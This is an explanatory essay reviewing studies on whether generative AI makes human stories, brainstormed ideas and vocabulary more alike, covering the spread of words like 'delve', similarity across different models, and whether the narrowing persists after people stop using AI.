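*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote without AI. The rest could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence story ideas, with one group allowed one idea and the other up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers could use AI.

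Stories by people who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by unaided writers, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were. Writers who scored lowest on a separate word test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used a program to represent each story's content as a list of numbers, then scored how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to up to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on the full scale, but unaided writers' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so they amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Offering five ideas instead of one may have made so little difference because the ideas all came from one model, and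 because writers asked for only two or three on average.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but readers get less variety. They and other researchers later found the same trade-off in caption contests and collaborative storytelling, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*.

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalyzed experiments by Lee and Chung and found a much larger loss of variety. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped with others. HR Dive reports that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while every idea from people without AI was unique. Yet Lee and Chung had found that ChatGPT users' ideas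 were individually more original and useful than those of people who worked unaided or with a search engine, as Penn Today notes.

The usual effect is much smaller than the one in the toy task. A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 measurements from 19 studies. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334), according to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). At that size, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided work would be of its own about 59 times in 100.

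Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker for open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Only a few studies had compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, but they also showed a small loss of variety.

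Part of the measured effect may come from how researchers compare texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual similarity score depends on length. If AI changes how much people write, their texts could score as more alike without containing more similar ideas. This is less of a problem for Doshi and Hauser, who fixed the number of sentences, and differences in length can't explain why nine toys had the same name.

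Axios points out that people don't want varied answers about when a shop closes. Convergence does more harm in a brainstorming group, because the hundredth version of the same idea, such as a castle, adds little to the first.

### Shared words and shared ideas

People also pick up models' vocabulary, even when speaking. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended their analysis to April 2026. The extended analysis covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes. They used software to exclude scripted speech, because a person reading a script may be reading ChatGPT's words.

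To find out which words ChatGPT favored, researchers had OpenAI's models edit texts written by people and compared the results with the originals. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. To estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined the usage rates of other words that ChatGPT neither favored nor avoided and whose use had followed a similar trend before its release.

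Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted (uncertainty range 22% to 63%). The increase was about 31% in business podcasts but only 9% in a general sample, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the evidence was strong for only 13 words.

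Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding the word once they recognized it as a sign of AI. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common.

An experiment with 496 people supports the claim that talking to a chatbot can cause such changes. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's word choices.

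This effect is similar in size to what other studies have found when people talk to each other. A chatbot differs from an ordinary conversation partner mainly in how many people it talks to.

More frequent use of "delve" doesn't necessarily reduce variety, however. People who add an uncommon word to their vocabulary may have more words to choose from, and Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the use of words that ChatGPT avoided. Two people who both say "meticulous" can also still hold different opinions.

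Studies of written text show more uniformity, but it is harder to tell whether a person or AI wrote the text. Lee describes Juzek's analysis of news in 34 languages, which found that 20 words AI favors became more common in 26 of the languages. The average increase was 15.1%. AI may have written parts of some articles, so the figure doesn't show how much journalists' own vocabulary has changed.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). When language models polished or rewrote people's texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, though the texts kept their main content. Variability in published writing also dropped sharply around ChatGPT's release, according to SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026). Researchers were worse at inferring people's traits from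 their writing after a model had edited it, so the lost variety had carried information about the writers.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that similar language doesn't imply similar ideas and that studies rarely separate the two. He tried to separate them in computer programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science competition site, by measuring the similarity of the programs' text and the similarity of their approaches separately. Programs in the same contest had become more alike in their text, but he found no sign that their approaches had converged.

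This objection is strong against evidence from word counts but weaker against the brainstorming studies, where people proposed the same toy. Programming contests may also be unusual, since contestants can see from their scores when a different approach works better. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) argues instead that the convergence goes deeper than style. *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds* quotes an NBC News report on a study in which heavy users of language models gave answers that differed in meaning from other people's. This is evidence that AI changes what people argue, but people's arguments can change without becoming more alike.

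An experiment by Padmakumar and He bears more directly on argument. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that people who wrote argumentative essays with an assistant-style model produced a less diverse set of essays. But the writers may not have believed everything they submitted.

### Different models, similar answers

People who use different models could balance each other out if the models gave very different answers. The Decoder reports that when Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers fell into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Models from different companies sometimes used identical phrases. According to KQED, several of the models came from China, and their answers resembled those of the American models.

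Dolan describes a study by Wenger and Kenett that gave 22 models and 102 people the same creativity tests. Individually, the models did about as well as the average person or slightly better on most of the tests, but their answers were much more alike than the people's. When the researchers changed the settings to make the output more random, the models wrote nonsense.

The overlap also has a cultural slant. According to USC Dornsife, models often give examples from American or European culture even when users write in other languages. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports a study in which chatbots exposed people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search did. Both findings concern what people receive, so they show pressure toward similar ideas but don't measure how much people's thinking changes in response.

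Better prompts can restore much of the variety. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), GPT-4 with no special instructions produced less varied product ideas than groups of people, but it nearly matched them when the prompt broke the brainstorming into small steps. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that newer models mostly lose less variety than older ones, and that AI agents came close to human variety when they deliberately explored different kinds of ideas. Asking for more ideas also helped, with no sign of diminishing returns at 1,000, although some kinds of human ideas remained hard to get from the models.

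Meincke recommends starting with human ideas and trying five models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The study of time metaphors suggests that using five models may add less variety than hoped. How people work with a model may matter more. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that people's ideas became less varied when the model led the work or offered suggestions, but apparently not when the interaction was question-based.

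These remedies work only if somebody wants variety. The castle is good enough for a person who needs one toy idea, and that person can't see that eight others have proposed it.

### After the AI is gone

Narrowing is much less serious if people recover between uses. In the bell-curve model of image generators, losing 20% of the variance in each generation left 11% of the original variance after ten. If a group of people lost variety at the same rate but regained half of all they had lost before each new round of AI use, they would eventually start each round with about 83% of their original variety.

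The longest test of recovery is *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), in which 61 students did creative tasks for a week. About half used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Everybody worked without it on days 1 and 7, and again in a follow-up on day 30. The table shows how similar the students' ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| | Never used ChatGPT in the study | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
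|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

By day 7 the ChatGPT group's ideas were no longer more creative than the other group's, but they were still somewhat more alike. On day 30, a little under half of the gap in similarity from days 2 to 6 remained.

This is weak evidence that narrowing can outlast the use of AI. The gap was larger after a month than on the day after the students stopped, which is hard to explain if the effect was fading. The students may have kept using ChatGPT in their own time, or the object used on day 30, a sponge, may have affected the result. Another measure, how widely the ideas spread out, showed no narrowing on day 7, although Liu and colleagues say that the narrowing continued that day.

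Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran a larger but much shorter test. They gave 460 people two minutes to think of unusual uses for each of three objects. Some people also saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and others saw seven strategies for finding ideas, based on a standard brainstorming checklist. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without AI.

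While the AI was available, the groups' ideas were about equally varied. Kumar and colleagues had expected otherwise, and suggest that people preferred to come up with their own ideas. In the round without AI, people who had seen the strategies produced less original and more similar ideas than people who had never had AI. The lists of ideas had no clear lasting effect. No group was given a checklist written by a person, so any shared method might have had the same effect.

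De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis also found signs that narrowing persists, but this evidence came from few studies and they call it preliminary. The best-supported lasting effect so far is on word choice, in Yakura and colleagues' experiment, which tested people only minutes after their contact with the chatbot ended.

None of these experiments trained a new model on what the affected people later said or wrote, so they can't show narrowing that passes through a retrained model. Morteza Dehghani, who worked on the study of 880,000 texts, warns of such a cycle. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training, because people now repeat models' habits even when they speak without a model's help.

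That is a reasonable concern, but their evidence is about words. Someone who says "delve" on a podcast is still giving her own facts and opinions, and a model could learn those. The loop also needn't reinforce itself. After people began to associate "delve" with AI, later versions of GPT removed it when editing texts and ended up using it less than people do.
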